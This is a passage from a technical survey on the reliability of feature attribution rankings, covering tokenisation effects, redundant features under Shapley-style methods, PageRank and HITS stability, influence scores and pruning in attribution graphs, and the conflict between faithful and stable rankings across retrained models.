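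*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get sentence scores, which can produce a different ranking from summing them. Suppose one sentence has ten tokens, one scoring 1 and the rest 0, and another has two tokens scoring 0.3 each. The first sentence ranks higher by sum (1 to 0.6), but the second ranks higher by average (0.3 to 0.1).

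Removing whole words avoids this choice, and some evidence suggests it is also more reliable. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that combining fine-grained scores into word scores didn't make explanations much more consistent. On tasks where individual words should matter, an agreement score never rose above 0.6. Methods that altered whole words directly were much more reliable. These were speech models, though, where the smallest units are much shorter than a text token.

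For language models, the best unit for assigning credit depends on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares words with sentences for three methods that trace a model's output back to earlier parts of a conversation, using 20 conversations and 122 outputs. Averaged attention worked better with sentences, probably because attention tends to spike on punctuation and special tokens, and longer units smooth out the spikes. A method called AttnTrace worked better with words, which raised the share of true sources it found on one benchmark by 0.28, but it needs far more runs of the model for words than for sentences. Sarpong and Commey list the choice of unit, which could range from parts of a token to whole documents, among the open problems for language models.

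The toy model assumes that splitting a word doesn't change the model's behaviour, which is only approximately true in practice. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that models give a string of characters significantly higher probability when it is a single token than when it is split, and that this effect grows during training. The experiments mostly used small English-language models and measured the text a model produces rather than the text it reads. Still, they suggest that a change in importance scores after a split may partly reflect a change in the model's behaviour.

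It can be hard to tell whether attention shifts because of how a word is capitalised or because the word is split into more tokens. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) found that unusual capitalisation shifts a model's attention, and it concludes that models treat capitals as a sign of importance. But unusual capitalisation also splits words into more tokens, which could explain the shifts. The shifts went in the same direction for three families of tokenizers. This is suggestive, but if all three families split oddly capitalised words, their agreement can't rule out that explanation. A better test would compare words that have the same number of tokens with usual and unusual capitalisation.

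*Inside the LLM Word Factory* collects 8,933 English words that the tokenizer of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, can represent as one token, and compares the model's internal activity for the whole and split versions of each word. Computing importance scores for both versions, and checking whether the model's output changed, would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the split alone.

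### When either copy is enough

The opposite problem arises when a text contains "good" twice and either copy is enough to produce the word's full effect. We can replace g in the toy model with g₁ + g₂ − g₁g₂, which is 1 if either copy is present. Deleting one copy then leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both removes the word's whole effect.

| Method | Each "good" in "good good film" | Each "good" in "not good good film" | "Not" in "not good good film" |
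|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Add-one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | ½ | 1/6 | −4/3 |
| Banzhaf | ½ | 0 | −3/2 |
| Owen, copies grouped | ½ | 0 | −1 |

In "good good film", leave-one-out ranks both copies of "good" level with "film", which has no effect. Add-one gives each copy full credit, and the Shapley value gives each copy half. When the text also contains "not", the Shapley value no longer gives each copy half of what a single "good" would score. A single "good" would score 0, but each copy scores 1/6, because at least one copy is now added before "not" in two thirds of the orderings.

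*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) includes a lemma that each of m identical features keeps 1/m of the original SHAP credit. This can distort a ranking. A feature worth 1 that appears in ten identical columns would get 0.1 per column and rank below a feature worth 0.2. The paper also adds copies of features to malware data. With one copy of each feature, about half of the SHAP credit in LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees, moved to the copies, as the lemma predicts, while accuracy stayed the same. With XGBoost, a similar program, some groups of original features lost more than 80% of their credit and others briefly gained credit. So the lemma does not reliably predict how much credit a feature will lose in a particular model.

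We can check for redundancy by deleting both copies at once. *TempShap* (2026), which scores each feature at each time step of a forecast, compares scores against this joint effect. In a test with two equally noisy copies of one signal, its Shapley-based method gave the pair a total score roughly equal to their joint effect. Its rankings also predicted the effect of deletions better than leave-one-out rankings did in all nine combinations of dataset and model, though the methods nearly tied where redundancy was rare.

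Symmetry doesn't require two occurrences of the same word to get equal scores if they play different roles. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Anna". It measures how much each "Ben" contributes to the wrong answer, "Ben". The first "Ben" got more credit than the second in all five Pythia models tested (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters). In three of them, the second had a negative score, because certain attention heads use the repetition to suppress the name.

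### The redundancy-collapse axiom

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an axiom for features that carry the same information. They describe a noisy copy of feature xᵢ by

xⱼ = αxᵢ + √(1 − α²) Z,

where Z is independent noise and the copy becomes exact as α approaches 1. The axiom compares two lists of scores. To get one list, we score all the features and then delete the copy's score. To get the other, we merge the copy into the original, which changes its value from xᵢ to xᵢ + αxᵢ, and score the features that remain. As α approaches 1, the two lists must agree.

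SHAP violates this axiom even for f = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Each feature scores 1, so deleting the copy's score leaves 1, but the merged feature has a value of 2 and scores 2. Any other method that satisfies symmetry and completeness also violates the axiom, because it must assign the same scores.

Sengupta and colleagues reach the same conclusion about exact SHAP, but their proof has a gap. They take a model that includes the product λxᵢxⱼ and argue that the scores of the original and the copy can still differ as the copy becomes exact. For normally distributed features with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, conditional removal gives the two features scores for this product that differ by λα(xᵢ² − xⱼ²), which shrinks to zero as xⱼ approaches xᵢ.

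They also apply the axiom inconsistently. They accept that integrated gradients satisfies it when it gives equal scores to the copies in a symmetric model, but they reject *mutual information*, a measure of how much a feature reveals about the output, because it gives each copy the same positive score. By the standard they use for integrated gradients, exact SHAP would also satisfy the axiom in symmetric models.

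Sengupta and colleagues reasonably point out that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit shouldn't change which factor looks important. But this is a reason to add the copies' scores, not to delete one of the copies. In the example, adding them gives 1 + 1 = 2, which matches the merged feature's score. The Owen value guarantees this match whenever the copies form a group and merging them doesn't change the output.

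Deleting a score makes more sense for someone who wants to keep one feature from each set of duplicates, such as an engineer deciding which sensors to buy. *MinShap* (2026) separates whether a feature is redundant given all the others from how much it contributes. It scores each feature by its smallest marginal contribution over all the orders in which features can be added, instead of the average. In "good good film", both copies of "good" get zero because each adds nothing when it is added second. Someone who removed every feature with a score of zero would lose both copies and the information they share.

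Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues take a more moderate view of SHAP in a later paper, *MCIR* (2026), writing that different allocations among correlated features do not reflect "a universal failure of Shapley values". Their own score, MCIR, measures the information a feature adds beyond its most closely related features, as a share of the information all these features carry together. Two exact copies therefore score zero if each counts as one of the other's most closely related features. After the copies are merged, the remaining feature can have a positive score, so MCIR as defined in that paper would also violate their earlier axiom.

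### Merging nodes in a graph

PageRank satisfies both shared credit and no side effects when we merge *out-twins*, which are nodes with identical outgoing links but possibly different incoming links. The merged node has their combined weight and all their incoming links. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* states these properties of merging as the Node Redirect axiom.

In the seven-node graph, a and b are out-twins because each links only to y. Merging them produces a node with a weight and a score of 2, and y's score stays at 2.7.

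The axiom doesn't cover nodes that share only their incoming links. Suppose s links to p and q, p links to r, and q links to t and u. With a damping factor of 0.85 and a weight of 1 for each node, p and q score 1.425 each, r scores 2.21, and t and u score 1.61 each. If we merge p and q and keep all three outgoing links, the merged node scores 2.85, as shared credit requires. But it divides its credit equally among r, t and u, so all three score 1.81 and r no longer ranks above t and u.

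Weights matter when we split a node instead of merging two. If we split node a into two nodes that both link to y and have a weight of ½ each, y's score stays at 2.7. If each has a weight of 1, y's score rises to 3.55, above that of w, which was tied with y before the split. A PageRank score that gives every token the same weight therefore gives a word more influence when the tokenizer cuts it into more pieces.

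Attention graphs rarely meet the conditions for Node Redirect. In a left-to-right language model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a tokenizer splits "good" into two pieces, the second piece puts at least a little weight on itself, but the first can't put any weight on the second. The two pieces are therefore never out-twins within a standard attention head, so the axiom doesn't apply to them.

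## Whether small edits to a graph may reorder it

Rank monotonicity ensures that a node doesn't fall in the ranking when it gains a link, but it doesn't limit how an edit reorders the other nodes. In the seven-node graph, deleting two links to y moved z below w, although the links into z and w stayed the same. We might hope that a few such edits to a large graph would leave most of the order intact, because web pages gain and lose links every day and the weights in an attribution graph are only estimates.

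Borodin and colleagues measure the size of an edit by the *link distance* between two graphs with the same nodes, which is the number of links that appear in only one of them. Moving a link counts as two edits, a removal and an addition. They define two kinds of stability, both of which allow a fixed number of edits, k, and consider the worst case as the number of nodes, n, grows.

- **Score stability:** the total change in the scores, after rescaling, becomes negligible compared with the largest change possible.
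- **Rank stability:** the share of node pairs that swap order falls to zero. A strict version also counts pairs that tie in only one of the two graphs.

### Stable ranks without stable scores

Strict rank locality means that changing the links into some nodes never alters the order of the others. This guarantees rank stability. Editing k links changes the incoming links of at most k nodes, so any pair that changes order must include one of those nodes. Each node belongs to n − 1 pairs, so at most k(n − 1) of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs can change, a share of at most 2k/n. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, three edits can reorder at most 0.6% of the pairs.

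Locality doesn't guarantee stable scores. Borodin and colleagues consider a method that gives each node a score of n raised to the power of its in-degree, where n is the number of nodes. This method is local and ranks the nodes as in-degree does. Suppose each of 1,000 nodes has one incoming link and so scores 1,000. If one node gains a second link, its score rises to a million and its share of the total jumps from 0.1% to about 50%. The only change to the ranking is that this node moves to the top.

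In-degree has stable ranks because it is local. Its scores are also stable, because k edits change the in-degrees by at most k in total, which is very little in a graph with many links.

### HITS can switch from one group to another

HITS, which Jon Kleinberg proposed in 1998 for web search, gives every page two scores. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. The algorithm starts with equal scores, applies the two rules in turn, rescales the results and repeats until the scores converge.

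Borodin and colleagues use two separate groups of equal size to show how unstable authority scores can be. Every page links to all the others in its group, and one extra page has a single link into the first group. With ten pages in each group, every round multiplies the authority scores in the second group by 81 and those in the first by about 81.1. This difference compounds until the first group has all the weight. If the extra page moves its link to the second group, all the weight moves too, and nearly half of all pairs swap order. Making the groups larger does not remove the instability.

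*Rank-Stability and Rank-Similarity of Link-Based Web Ranking Algorithms* (Lempel and Moran, 2004) considers only graphs in which a chain of shared links connects any two pages that have incoming links, since one might object that comparing unconnected groups makes little sense. In its example, the pages form a line, and each pair of neighbours has another page that links to both. Two more pages link to one end of the line, and HITS ranks the pages in order from that end. Moving those two links to the other end reverses the ranking.

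Ng, Zheng and Jordan (2001), in *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability*, trace the problem to the gap between the two largest growth factors (eigenvalues) of a matrix that records which pages share incoming links. A large gap protects the scores against small edits, as long as no page has too many outgoing links. When the gap is small, some small edits can change the scores greatly. In one of their examples, 100 pages link to Al Gore's website and 103 link to George W. Bush's, so HITS gives all the authority to Bush's site. Adding one page that links to both raises Gore's score from zero to about 30% of Bush's, and adding five raises it to about 74%.

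HITS can be stable on some kinds of graph. Donato, Leonardi and Tsaparas (2006), in *Stability and Similarity of Link Analysis Ranking Algorithms*, study random graphs in which the chance of a link from one page to another is the product of the first page's quality as a hub and the second's quality as an authority. Under some restrictive assumptions, HITS scores on these graphs are stable with high probability and close to those of in-degree.

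### Small changes in PageRank scores can reverse many pairs

Ng and colleagues prove a limit on how much PageRank scores can change. If the scores sum to 1 and we change the outgoing links of some pages, the total change is at most

2/(1 − α) × (the combined score of those pages before the edit).

With the usual damping factor of 0.85, the multiplier is about 13.3. In the proof, two surfers browse the web, one on the old graph and one on the new. They start on the same page, make the same random jumps and follow the same links whenever they can. They can separate only after visiting an edited page, and their next random jump brings them back together. If surfers rarely visit the edited pages, the two are nearly always on the same page, so the old and new scores must be similar.

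The condition number, a standard measure from numerical analysis, is of similar size. PageRank scores solve a system of linear equations, and the condition number limits how much small relative errors in the equations can be magnified in the solution. If every page has outgoing links and none links to itself, the condition number is (1 + α)/(1 − α) when we measure size by sums of absolute values. That is about 12.3 at α = 0.85 and 199 at α = 0.99, so following longer paths makes the scores more sensitive.

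An edit to a high-scoring page can still have a large effect. Suppose 1,000 pages link only to p, and p links only to q. If p moves its link from q to a new target, about 28% of the total score moves with it, and adding more pages that link to p doesn't reduce this share. PageRank therefore doesn't meet the original definition of score stability. It does meet a later definition by Lee and Borodin, described by Borodin and colleagues, which allows larger changes when the edited pages matter more.

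Ranks can change greatly even when the edited page has a very low score. In an example from Lempel and Moran, a central page exchanges links with every other page. Two intermediate pages, h₁ and h₂, each receive a link from a different page, and each links to a separate group of pages. Another page, y, links to h₁. With 100 pages in each group and α = 0.85, moving y's link from h₁ to h₂ changes the scores as follows, in multiples of y's score.

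| Page | y links to h₁ | y links to h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.85 | 1.425 |
| h₂ | 1.425 | 1.85 |
| Each page in the first group | 1.0156 | 1.0120 |
| Each page in the second group | 1.0120 | 1.0156 |
| y | 1 | 1 |

The edit shifts the scores by only about 0.4% of their total, well within the limit, but 47% of all pairs swap order. So many pairs can swap because the two groups were nearly tied. The ranking discards the size of the gap, so a 0.4% difference between two pages counts as much as a 400% difference. Software that keeps only the top 103 nodes would replace 100 of them after this one edit.

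Two pages can swap order only if the gap between their scores is no larger than the total change in scores. If the gap exceeds Ng and colleagues' limit on that change for a given edit, the edit can't swap the two pages. This is an inference from their theorem, which is about scores rather than order.

Lempel and Moran stress that their results describe the worst case and may not reflect a typical web graph. In a test on ordinary data, Ng and colleagues ranked machine learning papers by their citations, then repeated the ranking five times with a random 30% of the papers missing each time. The paper that HITS had ranked fourth came 4th, 52nd, 20th, 23rd and 4th. PageRank's top ten papers never fell below 11th place when they remained in the data. This is only one database, but it suggests that near-ties on the scale of Lempel and Moran's example may be uncommon near the top of a real ranking.

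### Influence in attribution graphs

Researchers who study neural networks face a similar problem when they score the nodes of an attribution graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, the nodes are internal features, input tokens, possible output tokens and "error nodes", which stand for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. A node's *influence* on the output includes indirect effects as well as the direct ones that the links measure, and the calculation has three steps:

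1. Replace each weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights of the links into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply the weights along each path from the node to the output, then add the results for all such paths.

Let A be the table of weights after step 2, with targets in the rows and sources in the columns. The sum over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

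A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of B. If there are several possible output tokens, we average their rows, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. The paper's pseudocode omits a transpose here and, as written, would give every node a score of zero, because no links leave the output nodes.

The next step is to *prune* the graph. By default, pruning keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence. It then recalculates the scores on the smaller graph and keeps the links that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. *Circuit Tracing* describes both thresholds as arbitrary choices that balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph a manageable size.

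*SCAN* (2026), a method for editing a model's knowledge, also adds up direct and indirect effects with a matrix formula and then applies a cumulative threshold. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also applies a threshold, 95% by default, which typically reduces 600–5,000 features to 200–700.

*Circuit Tracing* describes its influence formula as a Neumann series, a standard type of matrix sum. The formula is also a version of Katz's index on the graph with its links reversed, in which only the outputs start with credit and the final scores leave out this starting credit. The sum is finite even though no credit is lost, because the graph has no loops. Since the weights into each node sum to 1, the formula is also equivalent to PageRank with a damping factor of 1. The comparisons to Katz's index and PageRank are inferences from the formulas, but they suggest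 that influence will have PageRank's problem with locality.

A five-node graph confirms this. The output receives 4 from p and 6 from q, and q receives 7 from r and 5 from s.

| Node | Original influence | After weakening s→q from 5 to 1 | After pruning s |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| p | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| r | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.6 |
| s | 0.25 | 0.075 | – |

Weakening the link from s moves r above p, although no link from r or p has changed. Pruning s, the lowest-scoring node, has a larger effect, because r becomes the only input to q and receives all of q's credit.

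The original order better reflects what the model did. In the graph's linear approximation, p contributes 4 to the output and r contributes 3.5 through q. Pruning s doesn't increase r's contribution, but it credits r with the 2.5 that came from s. Rankings of the nodes by influence should therefore use scores calculated before pruning.

Larger graphs can have near-ties similar to those in Lempel and Moran's example. Suppose the output receives 5.1 from one feature and 5 from another, and each feature has 100 equally strong inputs. If the first link falls from 5.1 to 4.9, all 10,000 pairs with one input from each group swap order, while the scores shift by only 2% of their total. The smallest set that covers 80% of the influence initially includes 100 inputs from the first group and 20 from the second, and these two numbers swap after the change.

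Ng and colleagues' limit becomes infinite without damping, but another limit applies because the graph has no loops. Changing the weights on the links into one node can change the scores by at most twice that node's credit, including any starting credit, multiplied by the number of links in the longest path leading to it. This limit and the example with two groups are also inferences from the formula.

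### Paths that cancel

Because influence is computed from absolute values, a node can have high influence but no net effect. In the toy model f = g(1 − 2n), suppose one internal feature detects "good" and adds 1 to the output, while another detects "not good" and subtracts 2. "Not" and "good" contribute equally to the second feature. *Circuit Tracing* mentions setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, which changes the scores for "not good film".

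| Treatment of negative weights | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take absolute values | ⅓ | ⅔ | 0 |
| Set negative weights to zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Keeping the signs gives the same scores as the Shapley value and integrated gradients, because the two paths from "good" cancel. With absolute values, both paths add to the score of "good", so it ranks first. Setting negative weights to zero removes the second feature's effect, so "not" scores zero even though it reverses the output.

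Absolute values are a reasonable way to choose which nodes to show a researcher, because both paths from "good" are part of how the model reached its output, and the graph would be hard to understand without them. But the scores don't measure the effect of deleting a word, since deleting "not" changes the output more than deleting "good" does. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines influence as a signed contribution and takes absolute values only when ranking the features. Under that definition, "good" would score zero and could be dropped from the graph.

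### Thresholds and replacement models

Changing the pruning threshold for nodes doesn't reorder them, but it can change which ones a researcher sees. For one prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, a threshold of 70% kept 27 nodes, 80% kept 55, 90% kept 137 and 95% kept 236. The number kept also depends on how evenly influence is spread across the nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image-generating model, applied an 80% threshold to graphs for 51 image features and 35 text features. The pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features, even though the text graphs were smaller before pruning.

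In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) measured how much pruned graphs overlap when the thresholds for nodes and links both vary. The study compared nine settings on two small language models, using 50 short factual prompts for one and 20 for the other. On average, two settings shared only about a third of the links that either one kept. The overlap is low partly by design, because Parekh chose settings that were strict about nodes but lenient about links, or the reverse.

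Three other settings in the same paper had 2.5% of their links in common. Each setting kept every link that the stricter ones kept, so the strictest kept 2.5% as many links as the most lenient. This isn't evidence that the settings disagreed about which links mattered most.

The choice of replacement model can have a deeper effect because it determines what the nodes are. *Circuit Tracing* compares replacement models whose features affect a single layer with ones whose features can affect all later layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the single-layer version produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. Paths from input to output averaged 3.7 links with single-layer features and 2.3 with cross-layer features.

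Long chains can distort pruning because every node on a path gets full credit for the path's influence. Suppose the output gets 51% of its input from a chain of seven features and 49% from one other feature. Each feature in the chain scores 0.51, so the chain has 88% of the total influence, excluding input tokens. A rule that keeps the smallest set covering 80% of the influence would keep the chain and drop the feature that supplies nearly half the output. If another replacement model merges the chain into one feature, the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, and the same rule keeps both. The formula in *Circuit Tracing* allows such a case, though the paper does not report one.

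### How well influence predicts interventions

Researchers can check an attribution graph by changing a feature inside the original model and measuring the effect. On 20 prompts, *Circuit Tracing* found that a feature's influence best predicted how much removing it changed the output, followed by the weight of its direct link and then by how strongly it was active. For effects between pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

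This is good evidence that influence carries real information, but the test conditions were fairly favourable. The experiments held attention fixed, as the graphs do, and limited each change to a few layers. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that, under these conditions, the effects of direct links are almost guaranteed to match the graph, so the real test is whether the graph predicts indirect effects. In a broader comparison, the replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers.

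*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared link weights with measured effects in 300 conversations and found substantial agreement for all three kinds of features it tested. Features computed for each token best predicted the ranking of the effects, while "nested" features best predicted their relative sizes. The comparison covered only the 40 strongest links between layers in each graph, so it provides little evidence about the weak links that pruning removes.

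Parekh's results are less encouraging. He took the nodes that survived every setting, replaced their activity with their activity on a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for other nodes chosen to have similar influence. If influence reliably predicted a node's effect, the surviving nodes and those matched on influence should have produced similar shifts. The matching may have been imperfect, though, since links that survived more settings also tended to have much more influence. The number of settings a link survived only weakly predicted the effect of removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.29.

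*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that removing a node changes the activity of the remaining nodes, so the next removal acts on a different graph. A model's prediction can even change after a small removal but not after a larger one, because later components compensate for the damage. Scores from the intact model therefore can't be expected to predict the results of a long series of removals.

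*Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows that the way links are removed can greatly affect a circuit's accuracy. Its method removes links gradually and retrains the model between cuts. For circuits with 16 links or fewer, accuracy was 0.965 with gradual removal, 0.450 with removal in five stages, and 0.026 with a single cut to the same number of links. With more than 200 links, the five-stage version did about as well as the gradual one. The ranking also mattered, since removing links in random order produced circuits that were typically 50 times larger. But the gradual method allowed more retraining, so the results don't show how much of its advantage came from making smaller cuts.

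Retraining also makes it harder to tell why a ranking has changed, because both the model and the features used to describe it may have changed. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which studies edits to a model's factual knowledge, separates these two causes by building four graphs. It first changes the model but keeps the same "lens", the tool that describes the model's activity, to isolate the effect of the edit. It then changes the lens but not the model, so any further reordering must come from the lens.

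## Whether a ranking can be faithful and also stable

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change which feature ranks first, and so can a tiny change in the input. Users would like the ranking to stay stable in both cases, but retraining produces a new model, which may really use the features differently. A slightly different input goes through the same model, so a large change in the ranking is harder to justify.

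### Why retraining reorders features

Suppose two instruments measure the same tumour, and the best prediction adds their readings, x₁ + x₂. One training run produces the model 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, and another produces 0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂. The readings are nearly equal, so the two models make nearly the same predictions, but their coefficients rank the instruments in opposite orders. A class of models has the *Rashomon property* if it contains two such models for every pair of features in a correlated group.

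Caraker and colleagues base their impossibility theorem on this property. In their setting, each model gives every feature one overall score, such as its average absolute SHAP value across many inputs. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** if the model scores feature j higher than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stability:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
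- **Totality:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The proof takes four lines.

1. Choose correlated features j and k, a model f that scores j higher, and a model f′ that scores k higher.
2. By totality, the ranking puts one of the features above the other, say j above k.
3. By stability, it also puts j above k for f′.
4. But f′ scores k higher, so faithfulness requires k above j, which is a contradiction.

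They also estimate how uneven the scores become in gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The first feature the trees use absorbs most of the signal it shares with the second. If the two features have correlation ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the second feature's variance remains. Under idealised assumptions, the first feature's score is therefore 1/(1 − ρ²) times the second's.

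In simulations, they compared this formula with the number of times the trees split on each feature.

| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The formula's values are too low for deep trees at weak correlations and far too high for all trees at strong correlations, so it isn't a bound in practice. Caraker and colleagues call it an order-of-magnitude prediction. Correcting for how little a single split can capture makes the formula fit the one-split trees much better.

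The ratio depends on the type of model. It is infinite for the lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one feature from each correlated group and drop the rest. In a random forest, which trains its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. But the ranking can still flip, because even a tiny difference in importance determines the order.

### How often rankings flip

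The *flip rate* measures how often models rank two features in opposite orders, and its maximum is about 50%. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosting models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2% of the time, so correlation alone doesn't cause a high flip rate. The two features must also be about equally important. In a set of Lending Club loans, no correlated pair was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

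They then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 gradient-boosting models on each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%. The survey didn't measure how often the top-ranked feature changed, although their introduction says the "most important feature" changes in 68% of datasets. An unstable pair might rank 40th and 41st. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could pass the threshold, which helps explain why 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features had an unstable pair, compared with 93% of the others.

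Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative figure, because with 20 models, a pair with a true rate of 10% would pass the threshold only about a third of the time. But errors can also raise the figure. By their own calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of passing. With ten such pairs, the chance that at least one passed would be 54% if the pairs were independent.

Rankings were less stable for neural networks. Among 20 small networks trained on the breast cancer data, 87% of all pairs had flip rates above 10%, compared with 37% for gradient boosting. To check whether KernelSHAP's sampling error caused some of these flips, the researchers ran it 20 times on a single network with different background samples. Only 11% of pairs exceeded the 10% threshold, and only 4% did with larger samples, so most of the flips came from differences between the networks. The choice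 of test patients also matters, since the gradient-boosting figure fell from 37% to 23% when the researchers scored all those models on the same patients.

The evidence for language models is much thinner. Caraker and colleagues made ten versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, by adding random noise to its attention weights. They scored each token in ten sentences by the average attention it received and compared neighbouring tokens. Of the 59 pairs, 88% had a flip rate above 10%, and the rate for "not" and "bad" was 40%. But random noise is a poor imitation of retraining. When they instead fine-tuned the model on film reviews with five different seeds, only 14.5% of pairs had a flip rate above 10%, even though one of the five models ranking a pair differently was enough to exceed that threshold. The rankings of all the tokens in a sentence had an average correlation of 0.96. Caraker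 and colleagues present these results as suggestive, because the theorem's assumptions about correlated features don't fully fit token positions.

### One model or the data behind it

The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its condition, because one fixed ranking can't match two models that rank a pair in opposite orders. In an appendix comparing their theorem with Arrow's theorem about elections, Caraker and colleagues concede that requiring a constant ranking makes their result "trivially impossible" to escape.

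Faithfulness and stability contradict each other even without totality. Faithfulness to f requires j above k, faithfulness to f′ requires k above j, and stability requires a single ranking to do both. A tie violates their definition of faithfulness, which requires the ranking to put j above k whenever j scores higher. A tie would avoid the contradiction only under a weaker definition, which forbids the ranking to reverse a pair but lets it leave the pair undecided. The contradiction then requires all three properties, and the four-line proof still works.

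The more substantial claim is that ordinary training produces such disagreements. Suppose swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and the class of models has no built-in preference for either. Then swapping their roles in any model that scores them unequally gives a model that is exactly as accurate but ranks them in the opposite order.

This argument uses only the symmetry between the features, not their correlation. Correlation matters because it also lets features with somewhat different effects swap ranks. It is unclear how different the effects can be, because two tables in the paper conflict. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the two effects, one gives a flip rate of 48% and the other gives zero.

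A more basic objection is that a ranking meant to describe one trained model need not match another model's. If one model relies on perimeter and another on area, accurate rankings for the two should differ. Caraker and colleagues accept the distinction between explaining one model and explaining what a whole class of models learns, but reply that people routinely read rankings as facts about the data. For example, studies of the breast cancer dataset have published rankings of perimeter and area as if they were stable.

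The reply is convincing for scientific findings. If a researcher concludes from one model that perimeter matters more than area, that conclusion depends on the random seed. The reply is less convincing for decisions about individuals. In a simulation of loan applications, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of refused applicants would get a different main reason depending on which of 25 models was used. But a refusal notice should explain the decision of the model that made it, and an average over the other 24 could give a reason that this model never used. The disagreement does show that the lender's choice of model was partly arbitrary, which is worth telling the applicant.

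### Averages and ties

For people who want to know about the data, the proposed remedy is to train perhaps 25 models, average each feature's scores, and report ties where the order remains uncertain. Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH. The companion paper *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) finds that the independence of the models matters most. Even averaging models that differ only in their random seeds largely removes the bias towards whichever feature the trees used first, at least when the underlying relationship is linear.

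Averaging scores over models and reporting ties solve different problems. If two features differ slightly in importance, averaging over more models gradually reveals the difference. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the average flip rate within correlated groups fell from 18.7% with one model to 3.7% with 25. But if two features are interchangeable, the average difference between their scores is as likely to be positive as negative, however many models we train. Exact ties almost never occur in a finite sample, so we need a rule for when to call two features tied.

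Caraker and colleagues use a standard statistical test. For M models, they calculate

Z = |average difference in scores| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M),

and treat the pair as tied if Z is below 1.96. A tie in this sense means only that the models haven't revealed a difference. To keep the flip rate of the averages at 5%, they need about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference and σ is its standard deviation across models. For perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which requires about 120 models.

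They report that the flip rate for this pair fell to 30% when they averaged 25 models and to zero when they averaged 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because they had only 50 models and therefore no second average of 50 to compare with the first. Their formula predicts a flip rate of about 14% at that size. With enough models, perimeter would reliably rank above area. That ranking would be stable and total, but it would contradict nearly half of the individual models, so averaging sometimes gives up faithfulness instead of totality.

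### Partial orders and ranges of ranks

Another way to handle disagreement is to keep only what all the good models agree on. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives an example in which five equally good models all score x₁ and x₂ above x₃ but disagree about the order of x₁ and x₂, so the explanation leaves that pair unranked. It also leaves out x₄, because the models disagree about the sign of its effect. The remaining comparisons form a *partial order*, which we can draw as a diagram with arrows from more important features to less important ones.

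Partial orders can represent some rankings that tied groups can't. Suppose three features have average scores of 3, 2 and 1, and only differences above 1.5 are reliable. The first feature can't be reliably ranked above the second, or the second above the third, but the first can be ranked above the third. The drawback of requiring all models to agree is that one unusual model can remove a comparison, so training more models can only reduce the number of comparisons.

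A less strict option is to give each feature a range of ranks, such as "between second and fifth", with a stated level of confidence. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) does this with intervals that hold for all features at once. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) develops similar rank sets for a broad class of statistical models, with guarantees that don't require a very large sample. Its main examples are rankings of hospitals and universities, where an exact rank can also suggest more certainty than the data support.

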